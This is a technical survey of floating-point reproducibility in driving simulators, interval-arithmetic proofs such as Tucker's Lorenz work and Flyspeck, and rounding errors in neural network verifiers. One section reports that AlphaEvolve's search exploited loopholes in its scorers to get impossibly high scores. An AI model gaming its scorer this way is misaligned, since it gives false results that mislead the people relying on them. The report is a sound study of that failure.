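Chance and colleagues chose 1 cm as the largest acceptable deviation, because a tolerance of a metre couldn't distinguish a collision from a near miss. CARLA met this limit only under the restrictions in the last column. The researchers recommend ending a test at the first collision. In one test, even a car not involved in the crash began to deviate about five seconds after it.

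They hypothesize that thread scheduling causes these differences, and argue against rounding as the cause because it repeats exactly if the hardware and the order of operations stay the same. The deviations grew with the load on the computer, and giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced but did not eliminate them. In an earlier experiment with Unreal, a strict floating-point setting made no significant difference. The team could not confirm the hypothesis because it could not control the order of the threads directly.

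A standard deviation can hide rare failures. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. If those three had each deviated by exactly 10 cm, the standard deviation would be only 0.55 cm, well within the limit. An evaluator should therefore also record how far the most extreme run lies from the others.

### Driving tests that pass and fail

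A test is flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others although nobody has changed the test or the system. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) looked for flaky tests of an AI driver. They ran the driving system TransFuser++ ten times on each of 128 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Each scenario lasted about five minutes, and they counted eight kinds of violation, such as collisions and running a red light.

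In 40 of the 128 scenarios, the violation counts varied across the ten runs. Twelve scenarios had three or more different outcomes. In one of them, the car met another car at a four-way stop. It got through safely in some runs, but in others the two cars blocked each other or collided, and in one case a motorcycle was hit as well. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that slight differences in position led to these outcomes. Of the eight types of violation, collisions with other vehicles varied most, while the number of collisions with pedestrians never varied.

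The true number of flaky scenarios is probably higher. If a scenario has a different outcome in 5% of runs, ten runs will all have the same outcome about 60% of the time.

In the scenario with the most outcomes, the variation had another cause. The car drove through a street barrier in every run, and its path looked the same each time, but CARLA reported between zero and five collisions. The team suspects a bug that lets the collision sensor record several collisions in one frame. Comparing paths as well as collision counts reveals this kind of error.

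The same study tested MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, in 200 scenarios with a small neural network driving. Each scenario had the same outcome in all ten runs, and the vehicles followed exactly the same paths. MetaDrive uses floating-point numbers, so rounding alone doesn't prevent exact repetition. At first, scenarios run one after another interfered with each other, until the team reset the environment before each one.

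Osikowicz and colleagues rule out TransFuser++ as a source of the variation in CARLA, partly because its parameters are frozen during the test. This isn't conclusive, because different kernels or atomic additions can still change a frozen network's outputs slightly. Recording the sensor data from one run and feeding it to the network several times would show whether the network contributes to the variation.

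*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and that the researchers discarded them. This makes the data cleaner, but a test case that sometimes passes and sometimes fails is often a near miss, which safety testing should examine.

Flaky results also mislead programs that search for dangerous scenarios, because these programs use the outcome of one test to choose the next. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied this effect in two open-source simulators and tried to recognise flaky tests by machine learning, which would reduce reruns. Delta debugging has a similar weakness. It shortens a failing test by removing one part at a time and restoring the part if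 the test no longer fails. If the failure disappears by chance, the method wrongly concludes that the part is needed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adapts the method to two such systems, including a mobile robot, and distinguishes randomness in the algorithms from variation in the computers that run them.

Robot developers often simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once on a GPU. Atomic additions could make the same copy behave differently from one run to the next, and the number of copies could also change the results, as the batch size does for a language model. To check whether the number of copies matters, developers can simulate one robot alone and then among thousands of others, with the same starting state and commands, and compare the results.

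### Finding the source of the variation

Before repeating a test, an evaluator needs to fix the time step, random seeds and software versions, and set the simulator to wait for the AI system's commands. The evaluator then runs one scenario several times on an otherwise idle machine and compares the complete logs bit by bit to find the first step where they differ.

If two runs of the same test produce different logs, something other than ordinary rounding has changed between them. Running the simulator on a single processor core, or under heavier load, shows whether scheduling affects the results. Replaying recorded sensor data tests the AI system separately from the simulator.

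If the logs are identical, the evaluator can measure how much the scenario magnifies small differences. To do this, the evaluator runs it again with one car starting a thousandth of a millimetre further along, or shifted by the smallest amount that the number format can store at that position. The timing is the same, so any growth in the difference comes from the scenario and the AI system. If this shift changes the outcome, the outcome will probably also differ between chips.

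Repeating identical runs adds no information, so the evaluator has to run the scenario many times with slightly different starting positions or sensor noise to learn whether a pass is robust.

### How many repeats a pass needs

The tolerance depends on the measured spread. Suppose a car must stay at least 50 cm from a pedestrian, and its smallest distance varies by up to 8 cm between runs. A single run at 53 cm is then not a clear pass. If the runs are independent and follow the same distribution, the next run has a 1 in n + 1 chance of coming closer than all n runs before it. After 99 runs, this chance is 1%.

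If an outcome such as a collision has probability p in each run, then n runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When none of the n runs has a collision, setting this expression to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision probability.

| Runs without a collision | Highest collision probability not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
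| 2,995 | 0.1% |

With five-minute scenarios, 299 runs take about 25 hours on one machine. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest spending the same time on at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each. This is a sensible first check of a simulator, but ten runs are far too few to show that any one scenario is safe. An evaluator can run every scenario ten times, then concentrate further runs on those with more than one outcome or a small safety margin. The evaluator should fix the number of runs beforehand, as with the seeds of a benchmark.

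Detecting rare deviations requires many repeated runs. Chance and colleagues chose 1,000 repeats because 100 might miss such deviations. If three in every 1,000 runs deviate, a series of 100 runs would contain no deviations about 74% of the time.

### Another machine and another simulator

Even a perfectly repeatable simulator can produce a different log on another type of computer, because rounding can differ. Polhill and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect in a model of a stock market. They rewrote one formula in an equivalent form in one version and reversed the order of a sum in another. The recorded output matched the original to six decimal places until step 1,926 in the first version and step 2,007 in the second, then diverged.

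Climate modellers face this problem whenever they change machines. Even a correctly installed model soon produces different weather on the new computer, so they cannot check it by comparing single runs. Instead, the developers of the Community Earth System Model run a large ensemble on a trusted machine, with tiny changes to the initial temperature, to measure how much the model's averages vary naturally. Many output variables rise and fall together, so the developers combine them into a smaller set of uncorrelated quantities. They then check whether a few runs on the new machine fall within the ensemble's range. A failure means that the new set-up has changed the simulated climate, perhaps through a compiler bug.

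Evaluators can test a driving simulator in the same way, by comparing the collision rate, the smallest distance and the time to reach the destination on two machines. Comparing collision rates takes many runs: an increase from 5% to 10% is about 1.3 standard errors with 100 runs on each machine, and 2.7 with 400. Evaluators can usually detect a change in distance with fewer runs, since every run contributes a measurement. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be larger than the other without assuming a bell curve. An evaluator who compares 20 independent quantities at the 5% level will find at least one false difference 64% of the time, so the rule for declaring a failure has to allow for this.

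Repeating a test in a second simulator checks more than repeating it on a second machine, because the second simulator has its own physics and bugs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes digital siblings, an approach that runs tests in two simulators and gives more weight to results on which they agree. The barrier bug in CARLA, for instance, would be unlikely to appear in both. Disagreement is harder to interpret because it may come from different tyre or camera models rather than from rounding or timing. Two simulators can also agree because they share a simplification.

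### What one collision can show

A single logged collision shows that the AI system and the simulator can together produce that event. Before attributing it to the AI system, the evaluator has to rule out a bug in the simulator's sensors or physics, which requires a log of positions, sensor data and commands. A collision that doesn't recur in a rerun may still reveal a real weakness. For example, the log can show that the system braked too late or failed to detect a pedestrian.

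One collision is weak evidence of how often collisions happen, especially if it comes from a search through thousands of scenarios for the worst result. A system that crashes in most runs of a scenario can also complete a single run without a collision. A useful test report therefore gives the number of runs and collisions, the range of the smallest distances, the load on the machine and whatever varied between the runs.

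## Turning a floating-point calculation into a mathematical proof

Repeated simulation can show that an event is rare, but a mathematical proof has to cover every case. Even so, several well-known theorems rely on long numerical calculations. The programs that perform these calculations round numbers, but they use interval arithmetic to keep the errors within proven limits.

### Computing with lower and upper bounds

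Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a pair of bounds. The interval [3.14, 3.15], for example, can stand for π. The rules for adding, subtracting and multiplying intervals are:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [smallest of ac, ad, bc, bd; largest of ac, ad, bc, bd]

Multiplying two intervals requires all four products of their endpoints, because the signs of the endpoints affect which products are smallest and largest. For [−1, 2] × [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8].

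The computer also has to round outward, with lower bounds rounded down and upper bounds rounded up. With three significant decimal digits, [3.14, 3.15] times itself is [9.8596, 9.9225] before rounding and [9.85, 9.93] afterwards. This interval contains π², which is about 9.87. In BF16, the sum (256 + 1) + 1 becomes [256, 258] after the first addition and [256, 260] after the second. The final interval contains the exact sum, 258, although ordinary rounding returned 256.

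The IEEE 754 standard includes modes for rounding up and for rounding down. A program that can't switch modes can round to the nearest number as usual and then move each bound outward to the next floating-point number.

### The dependency problem

The bounds are always valid, but they can be much too wide. Kearfott (2018) gives the example (x + 1)(x − 1) for x between −2 and 2. The rules give [−1, 3] × [−3, 1] = [−9, 3], while the true range is [−1, 3]. The value −9 would require x to be 2 in the first factor and −2 in the second. Interval arithmetic does not track that both factors contain the same x, so it includes this impossible case.

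Rewriting the formula sometimes helps. The square of a number between −2 and 2 lies in [0, 4], so x² − 1 gives exactly [−1, 3]. Splitting the interval and combining the results can also help. Halves give [−3, 3] and quarters give [−2, 3]. But splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. Cutting each of six variables into ten parts produces a million boxes.

A Taylor approximation often needs far fewer pieces. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with x − arctan x for x between 1 and 2. Direct interval arithmetic gives [−0.11, 1.22], which leaves open whether the function can be negative. The alternative starts from the midpoint, 1.5, where the value is between 0.517 and 0.518. The slope there is at most 0.693, the second derivative is at most 0.5 in size on the whole interval, and x is never more than 0.5 from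 the midpoint. The function can therefore differ from its midpoint value by at most

0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.409

This gives [0.108, 0.927] and proves that the function is positive.

### Proving that an equation has a root

Three decimal digits are enough to prove that x³ + x − 1 = 0 has a solution between 0.68 and 0.69. The table shows each step with outward rounding.

| x | x² | x³ | x³ + x | x³ + x − 1 |
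|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | [0.462, 0.463] | [0.314, 0.315] | [0.994, 0.995] | [−0.006, −0.005] |
| 0.69 | [0.476, 0.477] | [0.328, 0.330] | [1.01, 1.02] | [0.01, 0.02] |

The exact value is certainly negative at 0.68 and positive at 0.69. The function is continuous, so it must be zero somewhere in between. Its slope, 3x² + 1, is always positive, so there is only one root.

Ordinary rounding can mislead here. At x = 0.683, three-digit arithmetic with rounding to nearest returns exactly 0, which suggests that 0.683 is the root, but the true value is about 0.0016. Interval arithmetic returns [0, 0.01], which correctly leaves open whether the value is zero.

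### From an approximate solution to an exact one

Checking for a change of sign works for one equation with one unknown. For larger problems, mathematicians usually start from an approximate solution and prove that an exact one lies close to it. The idea comes from Newton's method, which improves a guess by subtracting the function's value divided by its slope. In 1948, Leonid Kantorovich extended the method to equations whose unknown is a function.

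Take f(x) = x³ + x − 1 again, with the guess 0.682. The slope there is about 2.39, and 1/2.39 is about 0.418, so define

T(x) = x − 0.418 f(x)

T leaves x unchanged exactly when f(x) = 0. The proof needs two bounds, both of which three-digit interval arithmetic can supply:

- At the guess, f lies in [−0.001, 0], so T moves the guess by at most Y = 0.000418.
- For all x within r = 0.001 of the guess, the slope of T lies in [−0.01, 0.006]. T therefore shrinks the distance between any two of these points to at most Z = 0.01 times what it was.

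If x is within r = 0.001 of the guess, T(x) is within Y + Z × r = 0.000428 of the guess, so T maps the interval from 0.681 to 0.683 into itself. Applying T repeatedly makes every point in the interval converge to a single point that T doesn't move. This point is an exact root, and the only one in the interval.

The general condition is that Z is below 1 and Y + Z × r is at most r. With many unknowns, a matrix replaces 0.418. If the unknown is a function, the computer can store only finitely many of its coefficients, so the proof must also bound the effect of the rest.

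The guess can come from any source, including an unreliable program or a neural network, because only the bounds have to be rigorous. But a guess that almost satisfies the equation is not enough to prove that a solution exists. For example, the function x² + 10⁻¹⁰ is almost zero at x = 0 but has no real root. Its slope at 0 is zero, so no multiplier makes Z smaller than 1, as the proof requires.

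### The Lorenz attractor

In 1963, Edward Lorenz published a crude model of the atmosphere with three variables:

x′ = 10(y − x)

y′ = 28x − y − xz

z′ = xy − (8/3)z

In simulations, almost every starting point seems to end up on the same intricate set, a strange attractor, where nearby points separate exponentially fast. Errors grow in the same way, so a simulation can't prove that the exact equations behave like this. The mathematician Steven Smale included the question of whether they do in his list of problems for the twenty-first century.

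Warwick Tucker answered it in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (2002). He placed a horizontal plane in the space of the three variables and studied where a path that starts in the plane next crosses it from above. This return map reduces a question about endless motion to one about a single trip. His proof establishes three properties:

- One region of the plane is a trap, because every path that starts there and returns to the plane lands in the region again.
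- At each point of the region there is a cone of directions, at least 5 degrees wide, that the return map carries into the cone at the point where the path lands.
- Lengths in these directions eventually grow exponentially, fast enough that the motion can't break up into separate smaller attractors.

Tucker's program covers the region with small rectangles and follows them one at a time through a series of intermediate planes. At each plane, it computes a new rectangle that contains all possible positions, allowing for rounding errors and the errors of the numerical method. If the new rectangle is too large, the program splits it and follows the parts separately. When all the rectangles have returned, the program checks that they lie inside the trap. It tracks the cones and the stretching in the same way.

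Errors grow exponentially, but the method still works because each rectangle has to complete only one trip. It also helps that the equations shrink volumes almost a millionfold per unit of time.

The program can't handle rectangles that come close to the origin, because the motion stops at the origin and a path near it can take arbitrarily long to pass. The program interrupts the calculation there, and Tucker bounds the passage analytically, using new coordinates in which the equations are almost linear.

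A reader who accepts the theorem has to trust Tucker's C++ programs, the interval library, the compiler and the processor. The programs are available from the journal, and Tucker found and fixed some bugs in them. In *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (2018), Immler certified the computations with a solver he had proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. His solver uses affine arithmetic, which reduces the dependency problem by recording how quantities depend on each other.

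The step from an approximate to an exact solution also works for the Lorenz equations. In *A database of rigorous and high-precision periodic orbits of the Lorenz model*, Barrio, Dena and Tucker computed the starting points of closed orbits to 1,000 digits and proved that each orbit exists by enclosing it in an interval of size 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger fraction of space than the familiar pyramid stacking, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. The journal's referees checked many of its claims and found them essentially correct, but they could not reliably check every step of such a large computer proof. The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification.

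In 2003, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants. According to Hales and colleagues, the proof combines a conventional mathematical text with three large calculations:

- **Inequalities.** The text relies on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, each with at most six variables.
- **Graphs.** Any counterexample would correspond to one of a finite list of networks, called tame graphs. A program has to show that the list is complete.
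- **Linear programs.** For each graph on the list, the program shows that a system of linear inequalities has no solution, which rules out the counterexample.

The third kind of result shows why a proof can safely use a floating-point search. Suppose the conditions are x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.6 and y ≥ 0.6. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.2, which contradicts the first. An ordinary floating-point solver can find which conditions to add and with what weights, and a checker then only has to do the addition in exact arithmetic.

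The team verified the inequalities with interval arithmetic and Taylor approximations. A few become equalities at one corner of their domain. Rounded bounds can't prove these, because rounding generally leaves the upper bound at that corner slightly above zero. The team instead calculated the corner value exactly, then used the signs of the derivatives to show that the function decreases away from the corner.

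Splitting the domains left Flyspeck with more than 23,000 inequalities to prove. Proving them took about 5,000 processor-hours in 2014. A second run on different machines at Radboud University took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results, so a random hardware fault is very unlikely to explain them.

The project corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the text. The formalisation also uncovered a bug in the original program for listing graphs. The original proof had never triggered it, but it left two graphs out of an early draft of the revised proof. Because Flyspeck follows this revised proof, Hales and colleagues do not claim to have verified the original text or its code.

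### What readers of the formal proof still have to trust

Most of Flyspeck runs in a proof assistant called HOL Light. Its kernel, the part that applies the logical rules, has only a few hundred lines of code. An error elsewhere in HOL Light can make a proof fail but should not produce a false theorem. As an extra check, the team exported the main argument and replayed it in another proof assistant, HOL Zero.

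Two parts of the project require trusting more than the kernel. The team proved the inequalities in many parallel sessions. HOL Light normally can't pass a theorem from one session to another, so the team built a modified version that accepts a theorem from another session if a digital fingerprint of the theorem and all its definitions matches. Producing the list of graphs required a search through about two billion graphs. This would have taken far too long in the kernel, so Isabelle/HOL translated the search into the programming language ML, ran it, and accepted the result as a theorem.

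No single file proves the whole Kepler conjecture. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) named a proof in a single assistant as the ultimate aim, but the finished version in HOL Light assumes the graph result, which was proved in Isabelle. Readers have to check that this result means the same in both systems. No proof assistant can check for them that the formal statement expresses Kepler's claim, so they have to check that too.

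### Floating point in proof assistants

A proof assistant can handle floating-point numbers in two main ways. The cautious one, used for Flyspeck's inequalities, represents each floating-point number by whole numbers. HOL Light then proves every addition or multiplication as a small theorem, without relying on the processor's floating-point unit. This is much slower than the original C++ code, so a separate search program first looks for a good way to split the domain and the lowest precision that will work. If the search makes a mistake, the formal check fails rather than proving something false.

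The faster way is to run the calculation directly on the processor. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq, can use the processor's FP64 operations and includes axioms stating that they behave as IEEE 754 requires. Lean, another proof assistant, can accept the result of a compiled program through its `native_decide` command. Lean then records an extra axiom, which readers can see by listing the axioms the theorem depends on.

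If a proof uses processor arithmetic, its readers have to trust several things besides the kernel:

- the translation from the logical formula to a program
- the compiler, which must not move an operation past a change of rounding mode or replace it with one that rounds differently
- the processor, which must round as the axioms state
- any mathematical library for functions such as the exponential, unless the proof includes its own error bounds

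Ordinary arithmetic units can meet these conditions, but the matrix units of current GPUs can't because they don't follow IEEE 754. A proof that used them would need a separate, proven bound on their errors.

### Numerical slack in constructions found by AI

AI systems that search for mathematical objects can exploit gaps in numerical checks. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite search programs, and a scorer ranks the programs by the best object each one finds. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the scorer instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was that the scorer checked a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, only at selected points.

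The clearest case was the first problem the team tried, which was to find how large the minimum of a certain overlap integral of a function can be. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the integrals numerically. The search always exploited the integration method, producing highly irregular functions with impossibly high scores. If the team tried again, it would allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, as it did successfully in similar problems. The overlap integral of such a function changes linearly between known points, so a finite calculation gives its exact minimum.

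Rounding errors are more dangerous in a search than in a single calculation. If a scorer wrongly accepts one object in a million, a person who tests ten objects will probably never notice, but a program that tests millions and keeps the best will probably find a wrongly accepted object and report it as a record.

For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the team compared a fast floating-point scorer, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that uses exact fractions. Many candidate functions had double roots, where a function touches zero without crossing it. Near such a point, a tiny rounding error can give the wrong sign. In a related problem about packing spheres, the team had to use extended precision and exact fractions.

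Sampling can sometimes become a proof if there is a bound on how much the function can change between samples. In one problem about the largest value of a polynomial on a circle, the team sampled many points, then checked the results with more. A polynomial of degree n can't change by more than n times its largest value on the circle per radian. So with degree 100 and 100,000 equally spaced points, the true maximum is at most about 0.3% above the largest sampled value, provided the samples are computed exactly.

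#### Solutions with and without room to spare

AlphaEvolve also found 593 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The scorer added up the overlaps between spheres. Georgiev and colleagues explain that with floating-point numbers the sum often can't reach exactly zero, but a sum below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough for a simple mathematical argument to turn the result into an exact solution. (FP64 numbers just below 2, the smallest allowed distance between centres, are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so measuring such a small overlap takes higher precision.)

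One argument of this kind uses points with whole-number coordinates. If every two points are at least as far apart as the farthest point is from the origin, then any two are at least 60 degrees apart as seen from the origin, so spheres placed in those directions can touch the central sphere without overlapping. Squared distances between whole-number points are whole numbers, so a computer can compare them without rounding.

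Spherical designs are harder to certify. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere chosen so that every polynomial up to some degree has the same average over those points as over the whole sphere. The error must be exactly zero, but the team accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸. Some of these sets would improve on published results, but the team describes them only as high-precision candidates. It leaves to future work the proof that an exact design lies near each one, which would use the fixed-point method described above.

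A scorer can have these faults even if it gives the same result every time, as AlphaEvolve's scorers did. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of hard problems in which deterministic programs check the submitted answers. Users also need to know whether these programs calculate exactly, with rigorous bounds, or only to within a tolerance.

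### Neural networks and fluid singularities

Researchers have also used neural networks to look for singularities in the equations of fluid flow, which occur when a smooth flow develops an infinite velocity gradient in finite time. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) reports new families of unstable singularities. Ordinary simulations are poorly suited to finding these because even a tiny error in the starting conditions diverts the flow from the singularity.

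According to its abstract, the solutions are precise enough for computer-assisted proofs. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) has the same aim for solutions with very steep gradients. The network supplies the guess, and the guess's small error helps make Y small. A proof still needs a rigorous bound for Y that covers the error everywhere, not only at the training points, and a value of Z below 1. Until someone establishes both, the result is strong numerical evidence for a singularity but not a theorem.

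### AI-generated proofs in 2026

Some results found with AI don't involve rounding. HorizonMath's survey of recent work mentions that the computer scientist Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 to find a formula for splitting a certain network into closed tours. Anyone can check individual cases of such a formula using whole-number arithmetic.

The best-known claim of the year concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity. OpenAI published both a written version and a Lean formalisation, which took another AI model 17 hours to produce, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. At the time, nobody had independently verified the proof, and the Clay Mathematics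 Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not accepted it.

Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but very hard to read (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). OpenAI has set up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and share new results.

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on a related problem, the Euler equations with an external force. They published Lean formalisations of their work before OpenAI's proof was public, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*.

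A Lean file is much easier to check independently than Hales's 1998 programs were, because anyone can run it through the kernel on their own computer. If a proof includes numerical bounds, the list of axioms shows whether Lean checked them in the kernel or relied on compiled code. A mathematician then has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions describe the intended problem. For Navier–Stokes, that means checking the equations, the allowed starting flows and the definition of a singularity, which is far less work than reading 166 pages.

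## Checking that a verifier's own rounding did not decide the answer

Most neural network verifiers calculate in ordinary floating point because it is fast. They lack the safeguards of a proof assistant, so their users have to trust that rounding didn't change the answer.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property fails. Many verifiers start with a quick search called an attack. If it finds nothing, the verifier tries to prove that no counterexample exists, usually by computing bounds layer by layer.

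Take a small network with one input x between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Neurons most commonly process their input z with the function max(0, z), called ReLU. Suppose the verifier is trying to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. With interval arithmetic, h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2], which doesn't prove the property. The verifier can then split the region at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero, so y is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero and y is again at most 1. The property therefore holds in the whole region.

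Linear bounds can make the split unnecessary. If z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. This gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, which avoids the dependency problem of plain intervals. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on GPUs. It won VNN-COMP 2026, the annual competition for neural network verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

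A verifier can also translate the network into constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. For a ReLU neuron with input z between L and U, where L is negative and U is positive, it adds a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U × a, h ≤ z − L × (1 − a)

These constraints force h to equal z if a is 1 and to equal zero if a is 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which commercial solvers such as Gurobi can search for a counterexample. A verifier is called complete if it would always reach an answer given enough time. A verifier that only computes bounds may return "unknown".

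### Where rounding enters

Rounding can make a bound false. If a neuron's input z lies between −2 and 1, its output never exceeds (z + 2)/3. With three significant digits and rounding to nearest, 1/3 becomes 0.333, and the line 0.333 × (z + 2) reaches only 0.999 at z = 1. The neuron's output there is 1, so a verifier that uses this line could wrongly certify that the output never reaches 1.

Solvers add a larger source of error. Because of rounding, a computed solution rarely satisfies every constraint exactly, so a solver accepts constraints that are violated by less than a set tolerance. Consider a single neuron with an input x between 0 and 1:

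h = max(0, 2x − 1)

Suppose the property is that h never exceeds 0.9999995. This is false because h is 1 at x = 1. The solver correctly computes the largest possible h as 1, and the verifier compares this with the limit using a tolerance of 0.000001. The excess of 0.0000005 is within the tolerance, so the verifier reports the property as proved.

A tolerance can also produce a false counterexample. If the limit is 1.0000005, the property is true. But a solver searching for an input with h above the limit may return x = 1, because h falls short of the limit by less than the tolerance. Running the network on that input exposes the mistake. A false proof is harder to catch because it provides no input to test.

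Later calculations can magnify a small violation. Suppose U is 1,000 and the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero. The constraint h ≤ U × a then allows h to be as large as 0.01 when the neuron should be off. Tighter bounds on the neuron's input make U smaller and reduce this error.

Rounding errors can make a verifier give a wrong answer. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents images that a complete verifier declared robust even though the network, when run, classified a nearby image differently. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) shows that a network can be designed to make a complete verifier give a wrong answer.

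Jia and Rinard mention solvers that can in principle avoid the problem by reasoning about exact real numbers or modeling every floating-point operation, but the verifiers of the time used inexact arithmetic because it was faster. Exact MILP solvers also existed, but they were slow and nobody had applied them to neural networks.

### A test with the attacks switched off

Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, tested five verifiers on nine problems from the SAT ReLU benchmark. Each problem encodes a logical puzzle with a known answer, and the network has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. They switched off the attacks to test the proof methods themselves, and allowed five minutes per problem. Two of the small problems, both of which have counterexamples, led to wrong answers.

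| Verifier | Small problem 1 | Small problem 3 | Correct answers out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | "proved" (wrong) | "proved" (wrong) | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | "proved" (wrong) | unknown | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | counterexample | counterexample | 8 |
| PyRAT, CPU | out of time | out of time | 1 |
| PyRAT, GPU | "proved" (wrong) | "proved" (wrong) | 1 |
| Marabou, CPU | counterexample | counterexample | 6 |
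| JET, CPU and GPU | counterexample | counterexample | 2 |

JET, Tsao and Talbot's own verifier, uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding. It made no errors but ran out of time on the other seven problems.

SAT ReLU is unusually sensitive to rounding because a counterexample must have every input exactly 0 or 1 and one output exactly at its limit of zero. An error in the last digit of a bound can exclude the counterexample. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, but they don't report repeating the runs in higher precision, so a programming error could also explain the wrong answers.

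In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all the SAT ReLU problems correctly, but with different settings that included attacks and an MILP solver. An attack that finds a counterexample ends the run before the proof method starts, so a good competition result can hide an error in the proof method.

The same paper compares Gurobi with an interval solver on a system of six trigonometric equations. Gurobi's values for three of the six unknowns lie outside the intervals that should contain the solution, but by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A discrepancy this small shows only that Gurobi's solutions are approximate. It isn't evidence that Gurobi gives wrong answers about neural networks.

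### Rounding the bounds outward

Outward rounding keeps a verifier's bounds valid. In the three-digit example, it rounds 1/3 up to 0.334, so the line reaches 1.002 at z = 1, above the true value.

DeepZ and DeepPoly apply this idea to bounds that track how neurons depend on each other. DeepZ writes each neuron's value as a central number plus a sum of error terms that several neurons can share. DeepPoly stores linear lower and upper bounds for each neuron. Both account for rounding in the coefficients as well as in the final numbers. They may still return "unknown", and Tsao and Talbot warn that passing those cases to an MILP solver can bring the rounding problem back.

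Outward rounding can be slow on ordinary processors. PyRAT repeatedly switches the processor between rounding up and rounding down, which probably explains why it solved only one of the nine problems on the CPU. Its GPU version uses PyTorch, which cannot control the rounding direction, so the guarantee applies only on the CPU. PyRAT entered VNN-COMP on a machine without a GPU in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), but on one with a GPU in 2026. Anyone relying on a PyRAT result therefore needs to know whether the CPU or GPU version produced it.

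A program can also round to nearest and then widen each bound by the largest possible error. For a sum of 1,000 products, the error bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of the products' magnitudes in FP32 and about 10⁻¹³ times that sum in FP64. Every layer adds more error, so an FP32 verifier can end up with bounds too wide to prove anything.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports this problem in GPUPoly, a GPU verifier related to DeepPoly. In FP32, GPUPoly could certify almost nothing on four of five image-classification networks. Even a version that underestimated rounding error lost most of its certificates on three of those networks. Murray was comparing GPUPoly with his own certifier, so an independent replication would be useful.

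### A certifier that uses exact fractions

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier that calculates with exact fractions. The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The tool confirmed that the certifier never certifies an answer as robust when it isn't, assuming that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

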